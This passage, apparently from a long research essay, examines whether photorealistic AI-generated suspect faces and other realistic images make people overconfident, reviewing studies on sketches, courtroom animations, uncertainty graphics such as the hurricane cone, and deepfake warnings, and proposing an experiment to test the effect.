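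Bonasera told Phoenix New Times that he completely understood the objection and acknowledged that a drawing conveys "a little bit more of the question of what's unknown", but he said the picture always remains the witness's. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, said, "One good thing about a sketch is it's sketchy." Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union said that people take a drawing "with a grain of salt" but may be overconfident about a realistic image. He worries less about pictures that are obviously wrong than about one with six subtle errors that add up to a different man. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, said that jurors know roughly how drawing works and can judge how far to trust it, but "no one knows how the AI works".

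All three are lawyers predicting how people will react, and none of them cited an experiment. Scott and colleagues' results support the general worry that a complete face leads viewers to rule people out because of details nobody remembered. Their experiment had no drawn faces, so it doesn't show that a photographic face does this more than a drawn one.

The suspect in the first picture looked strikingly like Bonasera, whose AI-generated action figure the department had posted one day earlier. Bonasera said he didn't see the resemblance, and joked that he was not the suspect. The resemblance may be chance, or both pictures may reflect what image generators tend to draw when asked for a white man with a moustache. Nobody looking at the wanted notice could tell which. A reader of *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance suspect sketches* (2025), an article in the police trade publication Police1, asked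 what would happen if the image closely resembled a known person who had nothing to do with the crime.

Goodyear seems to be the only US department to have published such pictures. Bryan Schwartz, who studies AI in policing at the University of Arizona, knows of no other, according to PetaPixel. Two developers had the idea earlier, and built a program called Forensic Sketch AI-rtist at a hackathon in December 2022. It used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 to turn a description into a "hyper-realistic" face. They wanted to save the two to three hours a drawing takes, but had not released the program three months later, according to *Developers Created AI to Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified* (Xiang, 2023). Their version would have removed the human artist, whom Bonasera considers essential to an accurate result.

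### Searching a database with a drawing

Some police forces run face-recognition software on the composite instead of showing it to the public. By 2019 at least half a dozen US departments allowed or encouraged this. The sheriff's office in Maricopa County, which includes Goodyear, told officers in a brochure that they could use artists' renderings in searches.

Searching photographs for the person in a witness's sketch mostly fails. In 2013, researchers at Michigan State University used a commercial program to search 10,000 photographs for the people shown in sketches. The program returned 200 candidates for each sketch, so a random list would have included the right person 2 percent of the time. The program's lists included the right person 4.1 percent of the time for artists' sketches and 6.7 percent for software composites. New York police also tried searching with sketches and found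 that it did not work.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology got better results in 2014 with sketches that an artist drew while looking at the person's photograph. Five programs searched 640,000 mugshots and placed the right one among the first 50 for between 18 and 27 percent of the sketches. A random list of 50 would almost never have included it. The programs and databases differed between the two studies, but the gap suggests that much of the failure comes from the witness's memory and its translation into a drawing. Face recognition has improved greatly since then, but better software cannot restore features that the witness forgot.

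Wessler told Phoenix New Times that running a sketch through facial recognition is "very much not how that technology works" and carries a high risk of false identification. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department similarly warned its officers that drawings "do not accurately detail precise features". A ChatGPT version of the drawing would have precise features, which might make the software's matches look stronger without making them more likely to be right. McFarland's April 2025 report listed facial recognition among the uses of AI that people were working on, but there is no public sign that Goodyear has run one of its generated faces through a database.

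## Whether realism makes people more certain

Officer Bonasera's pencil drawing and the photographic face that ChatGPT made from it both come from one witness's memory, so they deserve about the same belief. If viewers take invented details as known (premise 3), they will probably believe the photographic face more. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but researchers have run related experiments on navy screens, architects' drawings, courtroom animations and medical scans.

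### Lifelike displays

In *Naive Realism* (2005), Smallman and St. John reviewed their experiments for the US Navy on screens that show sailors where ships and aircraft are. They define naive realism as misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. Everyday vision feels easy, accurate and complete, so people expect a lifelike display to be just as easy to read.

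In tests of naming, memorising and finding vehicles on a screen, people consistently did better with abstract military symbols than with small three-dimensional models of the real craft. But they preferred the models and believed the models would help them. Real aircraft look much alike, while military symbols are designed to be easy to tell apart. A model also combines facts that a symbol shows separately, so an aircraft descending towards the east can appear to point the same way as one flying level to the south-east.

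People misjudge distances in realistic perspective views too, because depth shrinks faster than width towards the back of a scene, but people judge the two as if they shrank at the same rate. Smallman and St. John found the same mistake in 71 percent of line drawings by a large sample of psychology students. The mistake rarely causes trouble within arm's reach, so people seldom notice it.

The researchers also tested two aids for people who had to monitor a busy screen and might miss something during an interruption. A table of important changes cut response times by as much as 80 percent and reduced missed changes to zero. People who instead watched a high-speed replay of the missed period did worse than people with no aid, because they missed new changes while watching old ones. Many participants and some of the researchers' colleagues had expected the replay to help.

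Smallman and St. John invented the table, and their review gives few sample sizes. But Hegarty and colleagues later found a similar pattern with weather maps. Irrelevant detail slowed both students and Navy forecasters, and many of them still chose the more detailed maps.

These experiments measured speed, mistakes and preference, not how much people trusted the underlying data. A sailor who expects to read a lifelike icon easily is overconfident about his own eyesight, but he may still judge the radar's reliability correctly. A person looking at a DNA portrait needs to know how far to trust the prediction itself.

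Zanola, Fabrikant and Çöltekin addressed that question more directly in 2009. They showed 30 people large three-dimensional views of natural and built features in three styles: photorealistic, computer-aided design (CAD) and sketch-like. Participants rated their confidence that each style credibly represented the real place. Confidence was significantly highest for the photorealistic views, followed by the CAD style and then the sketches.

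This result supports premise 3 better than the Navy work does, because the study measured confidence at several levels of realism. But it had only 30 participants, and they may have had a good reason for their ratings. A photorealistic view shows colours and textures that a sketch leaves out, so it can fairly be called a fuller representation of a place. The participants would have been wrong only if they also thought the photorealistic view placed the buildings more exactly. The features shown were also real, so nobody had to judge a prediction.

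### Sketches of unbuilt buildings

The design of an unbuilt building is closer to a prediction, since much of it may change. For *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD* (1996), Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues sent a questionnaire to about 150 architects and architecture students in Germany, and 54 returned it. Each saw three pictures of the same design, which software had made from one geometric model: an exact line plot, a plainly shaded image and an imitation pencil sketch.

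The main results cover the two-thirds of respondents who regularly used CAD, about 36 people. Of these, 53 percent would show a client the sketch as a first draft, 33 percent the plot and 22 percent the shaded image (some chose more than one). For a final presentation, 8 percent would use the sketch. People who preferred the sketch for a first draft said it showed that the design was preliminary and did not draw attention to details the architect had yet to settle.

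Schumann and colleagues also asked respondents how they would suggest changes. For the sketch, 69 percent said they would draw directly on it, compared with 33 percent for the shaded image. Respondents rated the sketch best at stimulating discussion and changes, and the shaded image worst.

The team explained this with the art historian Ernst Gombrich's idea that viewers project their own experience onto the vague parts of a picture. A sketch has gaps for them to fill, while a shaded image covers nearly its whole surface. On this account, a sketch encourages viewers to regard the missing parts as undecided. Brandon Garrett's remark about police sketches relies on the same idea.

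The evidence for this is modest. Only about a third of recipients returned the questionnaire, and those who did may have been unusually fond of sketches. They reported what they would do, and no clients took part. Willingness to draw on a picture may not measure doubt well, since pencil marks look more natural on a pencil drawing than on a shaded image. The shaded image was much plainer than a modern photorealistic rendering, so the study may have understated the difference or missed some other effect of realism.

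Architects also learn to read a rough drawing as an early idea and a polished one as a settled design. As with pictures drawn from brain scans, polish stops being a useful sign once software can add it to anything. Viewers who still follow the convention will conclude that somebody worked out the details.

### Animations in court

Lawyers sometimes use computer animations to show a jury how an accident or a crime happened. Like a portrait, an animation must show specific details, so it gives each car one speed and one path even if the expert can only estimate a range.

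In an early experiment, Kassin and Dunn (1997) asked mock jurors to decide whether a man who died in a fall from a building had slipped or jumped. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the body lay either 5 to 10 feet from the building, which fits a slip, or 20 to 25 feet away, which fits a jump. Some jurors only heard testimony about the distance, while others also saw an animation. When the animation showed the fall neutrally, jurors' decisions agreed with the physical evidence more often than with testimony alone. When each side animated its own theory, decisions contradicted the physical evidence more often.

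Jurors were more accurate after seeing the neutral animation and less accurate after seeing the partisan one. Norris (2014) noted in *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making* that participants had a poor grasp of how falling bodies behave. The neutral animation probably gave them an understanding of the physics that they lacked, and the partisan one gave them a wrong understanding just as effectively.

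In a later experiment, 238 undergraduates read a trial transcript and heard the defendant's testimony either alone, with a still picture or with an animation. The odds of acquittal were about five times as high with the animation as without it. If 40 percent of the other participants had voted to acquit, about 77 percent of those who saw the animation would have done so. The odds rose on average across cases where the animation agreed with the other evidence and cases where it conflicted. A generated face is more like a still picture, and the still pictures had less influence than the animation.

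Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson (2006) found that an animation swayed mock jurors in a case about a plane crash but not in one about a car accident. Jurors can probably picture a car accident without help, so the animation had less to add. According to Norris, they concluded that animations may well influence decisions, but that little is known about why or when.

These experiments recorded verdicts, whereas *The Propensity Effect* (Roese, Fessel and colleagues, 2006) measured how likely people thought an accident was. The study concerned *hindsight bias*, which makes an event seem more predictable to people who know that it happened. According to the University of Illinois, 117 undergraduates took part. Some read descriptions of traffic situations with diagrams, and others watched computer animations. Within each format, some saw only normal traffic, some saw a driver make an error but not what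 followed, and some saw both the error and the resulting accident. Those who knew about the accident had to ignore it when they judged how likely it had been.

Hindsight bias was more than twice as large among people who watched the animations. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that people who watched the driver's error but stopped watching just before the accident were surer it would happen than people who had watched it happen. They called this the *propensity effect*. It occurred only with animations, and only when people made their judgments close to the moment of impact. The Psychologist quotes their warning that the clarity of an animation can create "a biased feeling of knowing".

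Of all the courtroom research, this study comes closest to premise 3, because it compared the same events in different formats and asked for likelihood estimates. Its results may not fully apply to generated faces, because the propensity effect seems to come from watching a car move towards a collision, and a generated face shows no such movement. The study also compared animations with text and diagrams, so it doesn't show whether a more photographic animation would have increased the bias further.

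*Hindsight bias, visual aids, and legal decision making* (Fessel and Roese, 2011) extended the warning to all computer-generated visuals because they may make data clearer while hiding gaps and uncertainty. This is a reasonable hypothesis about portraits, but the evidence for it came from accident reconstructions.

Park and Lee (2020), in *Effects of Computer-Generated Visual Evidence on Mock Jurors’ Legal Judgments*, tested whether knowing a picture's purpose changes its influence on jurors. Courts distinguish substantive exhibits, which are evidence in their own right, from illustrative ones, which only help jurors follow the testimony. Participants who saw visual evidence found the defendant more liable, although they could tell the two types apart. This suggests that viewers may not discount a DNA portrait even when they understand that it only illustrates a prediction. The result needs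 a fuller test, because Park and Lee presented it as a conference poster whose summary gives no sample size or effect size.

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging these effects. A juror who followed it would multiply the odds of guilt by the ratio of how probable each new piece of evidence is if the defendant is guilty to how probable it is if he is innocent. Suppose jurors fully understood an expert's testimony and then watched an animation that only acted it out. The prosecution would have commissioned the same animation whether or not he was guilty, so the ratio is 1 and the odds shouldn't change. The odds can properly change if the jurors hadn't understood the testimony, as with the neutral animation of the fall. A large effect alone therefore doesn't prove that a picture misled anyone. The experimenter also needs to know the right answer, and few experimenters in these studies did.

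Norris also questions the mock-jury studies because the jurors' verdicts have no real consequences. At a real trial, the other side can challenge an animation and the judge can tell the jury how to treat it. People who see a generated face on X have neither safeguard, so the courtroom studies may understate the danger of such images.

### Pictures that add little

In an influential series of experiments that McCabe and Castel published in 2008, undergraduates read short articles about brain research, some of which contained faulty reasoning. They rated the reasoning as more convincing when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. Commentators took this as a sign that brain scans have a special power to mislead, including in court. Some research, however, suggests that pictures persuade less than people fear.

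Michael and colleagues tried to build on the finding and failed, so in 2013 they reported ten replications of one of the experiments with nearly 2,000 participants. Combining their results with the original data, they estimated that a brain image raised agreement with an article's conclusion by about 0.07 points on a four-point scale, and concluded that the image had little or no influence.

Newman and colleagues found in 2012 that even a decorative photograph can make a claim seem truer. Participants quickly judged trivia claims, such as that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. They were more likely to accept this claim when it appeared beside a photograph of macadamia nuts, although the photograph gave no evidence about the plant's relatives. The team borrowed the word *truthiness* for this feeling that a claim is true. They proposed that the photograph makes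 the claim easier to imagine, and that people mistake this ease for truth.

In 2015 Newman and colleagues found that the effect appeared when the same person judged some claims with photographs and others without, but disappeared when each person saw only one type. Photographs seem to work by making some claims feel easier to process than the others around them. The effect might therefore be stronger in a social media feed that mixes posts with and without pictures than in a case file that contains a single portrait.

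*The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (The Jury Expert, 2013) warned that such images could affect trials even when they are unemotional and do not depict the event. A 2006 Australian experiment lends this some support. Mock jurors convicted 41.2 percent of the time after seeing gruesome photographs and 38.2 percent after seeing neutral ones, both significantly more often than jurors who saw none. Emotion therefore can't be the whole explanation, though photographs of a crime may also contain relevant information.

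The brain-image and truthiness studies tested pictures shown beside a claim, whereas a generated face is itself the claim. Someone can read an article about the brain and ignore the scan, but anyone who uses a generated portrait to search for a suspect has to rely on its nose and jaw. The replications therefore do not refute premise 3. They do show that an exciting early result can shrink almost to nothing in larger samples, which is a reason for caution about Zanola and colleagues' study of 30 participants and the single courtroom experiments.

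### A prostate scan made from two numbers

In *Technically Plausible but Clinically Misleading*, Maglalang Israel, Gedde and Fernandez-Quilez (2026) trained a diffusion model to generate prostate MRI scans from only a patient's age and his level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that doctors use to estimate cancer risk. They trained a second model that received no information about the patient. Both models were trained on scans of 992 men, and each then generated one scan for each of 425 other men.

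Age and PSA hint at the likely state of a prostate, but they do not show whether there is a tumour or where it would be. The team compared the personalised scans with the same patients' real scans, using an index of structural similarity on which 1 means identical, and the average score was 0.11. The scans made without patient information also averaged 0.11 when the team compared them with the real scans of all the men. The index can miss resemblances such as overall size, but by this measure a personalised scan was no closer to the patient's own prostate than a generic one was to an arbitrary man's.

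One radiologist with more than two years' experience in prostate MRI then judged 50 pairs of scans, each shown with the patient's age and PSA. The radiologist did not know that the scans were synthetic or which ones were generated using the patient's details. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Personalised scan | Generic scan |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical consistency | 5 | 3 |
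| Plausibility for the patient's age and PSA | 5 | 3 |
| Confidence in interpreting it | 4 | 3 |
| Risk that it would mislead | 4 | 3 |

The radiologist found the personalised scan more plausible in 76 percent of pairs and rated it riskier in 36 percent (18 of 50). Some personalised scans contained spots or changes in signal that looked like medical findings, although the two numbers could not have justified them. The radiologist warned of "over-interpreting findings that are not actually supported".

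These findings fit premise 3, since the invented details made the scans more convincing and led to a more specific reading. But confidence rose by only one point, from slight disagreement to neutral, and the increase came from a single person. Maglalang Israel and colleagues did no significance tests and describe the results as formative. Both sets of scans were photorealistic, so the study shows the effect of tailoring a picture to a patient, not of realism.

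The radiologist's ratings of risk also rose along with confidence, so an expert asked to look for the danger could at least partly see it. A busy doctor who hadn't been asked might be less wary. The researchers also didn't ask for a diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the scans would have changed a decision.

### Where the picture appears

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, argue that photorealism explains only part of the risk from generated images. People also respond to where an image appears, and to faces they recognise, official formatting and urgent demands. Even a flawed image can cause a serious mistake if the viewer defers to the sender. In July 2026, for example, Google added an experimental image generator to Google Earth, which people trust for maps, and withdrew it within a day after misleading reconstructions spread.

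On this view, people might believe the pictures from Goodyear because a police department published them, as well as because of their skin texture. Bonasera attributed the hundreds of messages the first picture brought in to its realism, but the picture might instead have drawn attention because the method was new and newspapers wrote about it.

Wu and colleagues support their argument with cases rather than measurements. They separate documented incidents from experiments in their review, and acknowledge that the incidents only suggest how features such as a familiar layout affect viewers. Most of the incidents also involve people who mistook a fabricated image for a real one. The medical imaging experiments they cite focus on the same mistake. In one, only 41 percent of 17 radiologists noticed without prompting that ChatGPT had made some of the X-rays. The argument is still plausible for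 people who know that a picture is a prediction, because a laboratory's letterhead could persuade them that the prediction is good.

### How strong the evidence is

Evidence for an effect of realism is *direct* if researchers changed only the realism of a picture of a prediction and measured how much people believed the prediction. It is *indirect* if they also changed something else, or instead measured something related, such as preference. None of these studies is direct evidence about generated faces. The table grades the evidence on narrower questions, and "direct" there refers only to the question in the same row.

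| Question | Closest evidence | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an animation of an accident make it seem more predictable than words and diagrams do? | *The Propensity Effect*, 117 students | Hindsight bias more than doubled | Direct |
| Does a more realistic view of a place inspire more confidence? | Zanola and colleagues, 30 people | Highest for photorealistic views | Direct for places, indirect for predictions |
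| Does a brain image make an article more convincing? | Michael and colleagues, nearly 2,000 people | About 0.07 points out of four | Direct, and close to zero |
| Does tailoring a generated scan to a patient raise an expert's confidence? | Maglalang Israel and colleagues, one radiologist | One point on a seven-point scale | Indirect and very weak |
| Do people believe more of a photorealistic predicted face than of a sketch of it? | None | Unknown | Absent |

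Companies and researchers also use generative systems to make images of flooded streets in a future climate and of the likely results of medical treatment. Here too, no published experiment appears to have shown people more and less realistic images of the same prediction and compared their stated probabilities with the true ones.

The evidence makes it likely that some pictures influence people more than the same information in words. Scott and colleagues' comparison of descriptions with composites also supports this. The claim that a photographic face influences people more than a sketch does rests mainly on Zanola and colleagues' small study and on what architects said about their drawings.

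### The missing experiment

To test whether realism makes people more certain, researchers need predictions whose true probabilities they know. They could photograph several thousand consenting volunteers and record each one's visible features. In one trial, the evidence might be that the target is a man in his thirties with brown eyes and dark eyebrows. If 200 volunteers fit that description and 140 of them have beards, a target chosen at random from the 200 has a 70 percent chance of having a beard.

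Each participant would then see this prediction in one of four forms:

- **Odds in words:** a list that gives the probability of a beard and of several other features.
- **A sketch:** one face, drawn in pencil style.
- **A photorealistic face:** the same face as a photograph.
- **An array:** twelve photorealistic faces.

The researchers could draw the faces at random from the 200 volunteers, with a new draw for each participant. Each face would be a perfect posterior sample, which avoids the narrowing that commercial generators would introduce. Software could turn the chosen photograph into a sketch with the same proportions, so that only its realism changed. A sketch leaves out skin texture and colour, so the questions should cover only features that both versions show. The researchers would truthfully tell participants, in a caption under every picture, that a computer chose it to fit the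 evidence.

Participants would answer questions such as "Out of 100 men who fit this evidence, how many have a beard?" The researchers should also ask about features that the list doesn't mention, such as a cleft chin. If 20 in 100 matching men have one, but people who saw one in the picture answer 60, the picture has probably led them to treat an invented detail as known.

Averaging the answers would hide the problem. Suppose that everyone who sees a single face reads it deterministically, as the man's actual face. People who see a beard answer 100, and people who see a clean-shaven face answer 0. Since 70 percent of the faces have beards, the average answer is 70, which is the true figure, even though every answer is off by at least 30 points. The researchers therefore need to measure how far each person's answer is from the true figure.

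They also need a standard for what a careful viewer could learn from each form. Suppose a viewer initially regards all percentages of bearded people as equally likely. After seeing k bearded faces out of n random ones, this viewer should estimate the proportion as (k + 1)/(n + 2). After a single face, the answer should be 67 if the face is bearded and 33 if it is clean-shaven. The table gives the expected results when the true figure is 70. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance between a person's answer and 70.

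| Form | What the viewer does | Average answer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds in words | Reads the number | 70 | 0 |
| Array of twelve | Counts the beards and applies the formula | 67 | 12 |
| One face | Treats it as one random example | 57 | 20 |
| One face | Treats it as the man himself | 70 | 46 |

Real viewers of a single face would probably fall somewhere between the last two rows. If the typical error were 25 points for people who saw the sketch and 35 for people who saw the photorealistic face, realism would have increased over-belief. If it were 35 for both groups, the over-belief would come from showing one specific face, and a rougher drawing style would not help.

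People who see only the list of odds would have an unfair advantage in this comparison, because the list states the answer. Three more groups should therefore each see the sketch, the photorealistic face or the array with the same list printed underneath. They could answer perfectly by ignoring the picture. If they did worse than people who saw only the list, the picture would be overriding the words, as premise 4 predicts.

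Earlier studies suggest other precautions. Each participant should see only one format, because the effect Newman and colleagues found depended on mixing formats, and a detective usually gets a single portrait. The experiment should use dozens of targets, since Scott and colleagues used only two, which gave quite different results. To see how beliefs affect decisions, the researchers could end with the task Scott and colleagues used, in which participants remove from an array of photographs everyone who does not fit, and count how often they remove the true target.

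If participants' average errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the study would need about 340 people per group, or roughly 2,400 in all seven groups, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. That is more than Michael and colleagues needed to show that the brain-image effect was close to zero, but it is feasible for an online study.

A second experiment could test Wu and colleagues' argument by showing people the same face on a police notice, in a laboratory report and in an anonymous post. If people found the face much more believable on the police notice than in the anonymous post, the authority of a police department that published a photorealistic prediction would make people more likely to believe details that no witness had reported.

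## Ways of showing uncertainty and how people read them

A single portrait is only one way to present a prediction. Weather forecasters have tried ranges, shaded maps, bundles of lines and percentages, and psychologists have measured how ordinary readers understand them. Many of these displays come with captions, so the research is also relevant to premise 4, that warnings do not undo the impression a picture leaves.

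### Mistaking a range for a fact

Suppose a forecaster expects a high of 41°F tomorrow and is 80 percent sure that it will fall between 36 and 46. Susan Joslyn and Sonia Savelli drew ranges like this as brackets, with the best forecast in the middle and a key that defined each number in simple words. When they asked people for the most likely temperature, 36 percent mistook the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the nighttime low, according to their paper *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021). Weather websites often show a daytime high and a nighttime low, and these readers assumed that the bracket did too. In the example, they would expect a high of 46°F. The participants' mistakes affected their decisions about issuing heat and freeze warnings.

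The researchers first thought their drawing was causing the error. They tried broken lines, then a bar with blurred, transparent ends, both of which design experts recommend for showing uncertainty. They turned the bracket around, put the key inside it, and added a line showing where the day's real high and low were. People kept making the error at about the same rate. Some made it even when the forecast was a single temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, where they had to add or subtract to reach the wrong answer.

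Finally, the researchers removed the picture and wrote the range out in words and numbers. Of the people who read this version, 94 percent correctly identified the high and the low. Overall, the people in this group trusted the forecast as much as those who saw the bracket, and made equally good decisions.

Explaining the bracket didn't help either. In a later experiment, the experimenter read the key aloud before people began, and they made no fewer errors on their first attempt. In another, people made fewer errors once they had used the forecast to answer a question. Such practice is unlikely to help much with DNA portraits, since a detective may see only one or two in a career and seldom learns quickly whether the portraits were right.

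Joslyn and Savelli think that reading an uncertain prediction as definite is a mental shortcut. One outcome is easier to think about than several, so people settle on one before they read the key. This is more likely when a format usually shows definite facts, as photographs nearly always do. If so, a photorealistic face should encourage the error at least as strongly as a bracket showing a range does, though nobody appears to have tested that.

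Training only partly prevents misreading. In one study, a third of the professional weather forecasters shown a map coloured by chance of rain took stronger colours to mean more rain. In another, nearly half of the experts, from fields such as agriculture and emergency management, took an area marked as probably near normal to be simply normal.

People also misread uncertainty expressed in words. Most people in a German survey thought that a 30 percent chance of rain meant rain in 30 percent of the area or for 30 percent of the time. In an earlier experiment, fewer people made this mistake when the forecast gave both possibilities, as in "70 percent chance of rain and 30 percent chance of no rain".

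Most studies cannot detect whether people mistake an uncertain prediction for a definite one, because researchers tell participants at the start that the display shows uncertainty. Researchers running a test with faces should therefore first ask participants what they think the picture shows.

### The hurricane cone

The best-known uncertainty graphic is probably the cone that the US National Hurricane Center publishes when a storm approaches. Forecasters draw a circle around each predicted position of the storm's centre, large enough to contain 67 percent of their errors over the previous five years, and the cone encloses all the circles. It widens because predictions for later days are less accurate, and its width doesn't show the size of the storm. If past errors are a good guide, the centre will be outside any one circle about a third of the time.

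Many people, including some emergency managers, misread the cone on a hurricane forecast map as the area the storm will cover. Ruginski and colleagues found in 2016 that people who saw a cone thought the damage would increase over time, while people who saw a single predicted path did not.

One alternative is to draw a set of possible tracks, which has no outline for people to mistake for the storm's edge. In the 2016 study, this reduced the misreading compared with the cone but did not end it. Padilla and colleagues reported in 2019 that people also expected more damage if one of the lines crossed their location. This is a mistake because the lines are a random sample of possible paths, so a town between two of them may be in just as much danger as a town under one. In a separate study of ice forecasts for shipping, people who saw many lines thought the forecast was more uncertain than people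 who saw the same information in other forms did, but both groups made similar decisions.

Boone and colleagues (2018) told some participants that the cone's width "tells you nothing about the size or intensity of the storm", and those participants were less likely to take it as a sign of either. This instruction may have worked better than the key beside the temperature bracket because it ruled out a specific mistake, while the key explained what the numbers meant. But Joslyn and Savelli's added line was also meant to rule out a specific mistake, and it failed.

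In 2026 the official graphic began showing warnings for inland areas as well as for the coast, according to WLRN's *See the changes in store for the 2026 hurricane season* (2026). The centre also issued a second, experimental cone that season, described in the National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*. It uses ellipses instead of circles because a storm can arrive early or late as well as veer to one side. Each ellipse should contain the storm's centre 90 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the circles. The public could comment on the experimental cone until November 30, and the older cone remained the official one all season.

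With the ellipses, the storm's center should fall inside the cone more often. But people will probably keep reading the cone as the size of the storm, because it still has an outline that usually widens with time. The inland warnings add more definite information to the same map, and Joslyn and Savelli suspect that combining definite and uncertain information encourages people to read the forecast as certain. Still, a warning for someone's own county is useful however that person reads the cone.

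### Counting possible outcomes

People often reason better about probabilities when they are shown as counts. A *quantile dot plot* shows a prediction as a fixed number of dots, each standing for an equally likely outcome. Suppose an app predicts that a bus will arrive in nine minutes and draws twenty dots along a timeline. If three dots lie before the seven-minute mark, the rider can count them to find that the bus has a 15 percent chance of coming before then.

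Kay, Kola, Hullman and Munson reported in 2016 that people's probability estimates varied slightly less with dot plots than with smooth curves, with variance lower by a factor of about 1.15. In a 2018 study, Fernandes and colleagues paid participants according to how well they chose when to catch a bus. People who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97 percent of the best possible payoff on average, five percentage points more than people who saw only one arrival time. Their choices were also more consistent. A written probability sometimes worked about as well, depending on which probability it gave.

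Another method is a *hypothetical outcome plot*, an animation that shows random possible outcomes one at a time, each for a fraction of a second. Hullman, Resnick and Adar tested this in 2015 against error bars and violin plots, which show the whole distribution as a shape. People who saw the animation judged much more accurately how often one quantity would be larger than another. For most questions about a single quantity, people did about equally well with all three formats.

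The animation helps because each frame shows a complete outcome. A reader comparing two uncertain quantities from error bars has to combine two distributions mentally, but someone watching the animation can count the frames in which one bar is taller. The count only approximates the probability. If the true probability is 70 percent, the share in 20 frames will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and watching 20 frames takes eight seconds at two and a half frames per second.

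### Blur and rough lines

Designers also use blur, fading, dashes and wobbly lines that look hand-drawn to show uncertainty. Boukhelifa and colleagues compared several of these in 2012 and found that the wobbly lines were about as intuitive a sign of uncertainty as blur, but that people liked dashes best.

Readers can usually tell from visual signs of uncertainty which parts of an image are less certain than others. In a 2009 study by Bisantz and colleagues, people ranked and rated map overlays that showed the chance of a thunderstorm. Their answers closely followed the intended chances when the overlays varied in brightness, saturation or transparency, but not when they varied in hue. Readers have much more trouble telling from a faded patch or a wobbly line whether the chance is 60 or 75 percent, so these signs are better suited to showing a few rough grades than exact figures.

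Visual cues such as blur and broken lines work only if readers know they stand for uncertainty. In temperature forecasts, the blurred and broken brackets did no better than the solid one, even with a key. The task probably explains part of any difference between these results and the more encouraging ones. People comparing several lines or patches look for what the differences mean, while someone checking tomorrow's temperature looks for a number.

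### From charts to faces

Counts are easy to use for features that have names. A report on the man in the DNA sample could show a hundred small figures and colour 89 of them to show an 89% chance of blue eyes, without implying anything about his nose. But a reader has to combine many separate facts, and a list of separate odds omits the relationships between them. If men with dark eyebrows usually have dark beards, separate percentages don't show that the two tend to occur together.

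A sequence of possible faces would preserve those relationships, because each frame would show a whole combination of features. If the faces were true posterior samples, the sequence would be the closest equivalent of a hypothetical outcome plot. Viewers could see that the eyes were always blue and that the jaw kept changing. Sero and colleagues rely on the same idea when they suggest showing investigators hundreds of roughly matching faces.

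It is less clear what viewers would remember. De Fockert and Wolfenstein reported in 2009 that people who had just seen four faces together were more likely to recognise the average of the four, which they had never seen, than the faces themselves. Someone who watched a sequence might therefore remember only the average face, which would be a better guess than a random frame but would not show how widely the faces varied. Another viewer might remember the most striking frame.

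An array that stays on the screen avoids some of these problems, but it could lead people to suspect a man more because he happens to look like one of twelve faces, just as they may overestimate the risk to a town because it lies under one of the lines on a hurricane map. Suppose that each face resembles one man in a thousand in a city with 100,000 men. A single portrait would then match about 100 men, and twelve varied faces would match about 1,200. A sensible detective would treat resemblance as a weak clue, but members of the public who took each face for a wanted man could report twelve times as many people.

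Scott and colleagues proposed blurring the uncertain parts of a face, but people are used to blur in photographs meaning poor focus or an attempt to protect someone's privacy. The users who asked Grok to sharpen the FBI's grainy stills treated the lack of detail as a fault to fix. Blur also fails for features with distinct alternatives. If blue and brown eyes are equally likely, blending them produces a murky intermediate colour that the evidence may nearly rule out.

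A pencil sketch is a more familiar way to show doubt, and Wessler and Garrett, the lawyers who commented on Goodyear's images, rely on that. But a sketch usually looks equally rough everywhere, so it doesn't show that a witness was sure about the eyebrows and unsure about the chin. An artist could draw the chin more roughly, but viewers would need to learn what the roughness meant.

No published experiment appears to have compared these formats for a face predicted from evidence. The closest evidence is Scott and colleagues' study, in which plain descriptions did better than pictures. Until someone runs that comparison, the safest choice for a named feature is to state a number in a sentence, which worked for the temperature range and which readers understood without training.

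### Warnings on fake videos

Premise 4 concerns captioned pictures. Many more researchers have studied warnings about *deepfakes*, AI-made videos or images that appear to show something that never happened, than captions on predictions. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with the same basic design. In two of them, Americans watched a minute of video, apparently filmed in secret, in which a fictional local official named John Carter admitted in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a version with a different face swapped in. A control group saw the recording with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words.

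Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Others read a specific warning that this video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Afterwards everyone rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". The table gives the average ratings from the second experiment, which had 275 participants.

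| Warning | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group, who couldn't hear the confession, averaged −0.29. The deepfake without a warning therefore raised the rating by 2.43 points, and the specific warning removed about 63 percent of that increase. The researchers call the remainder continued influence. In the third experiment, a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 87.5 percent believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56 percent of those who had read the specific warning.

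Some participants might have doubted the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky also looked at those who agreed that the video was fake. In the first experiment, more than half of these 52 people still judged Carter guilty because of what the video showed. But the group appears to include people who rated the video only "maybe" a deepfake, and they could reasonably keep some suspicion of Carter.

The researchers also acknowledge that participants had to judge a fictional man from a fictional fake, so some may have answered as they would about a film character, who is guilty in the story even though an actor plays him. The participants' written explanations gave no sign of this confusion, but the experiments can't rule it out.

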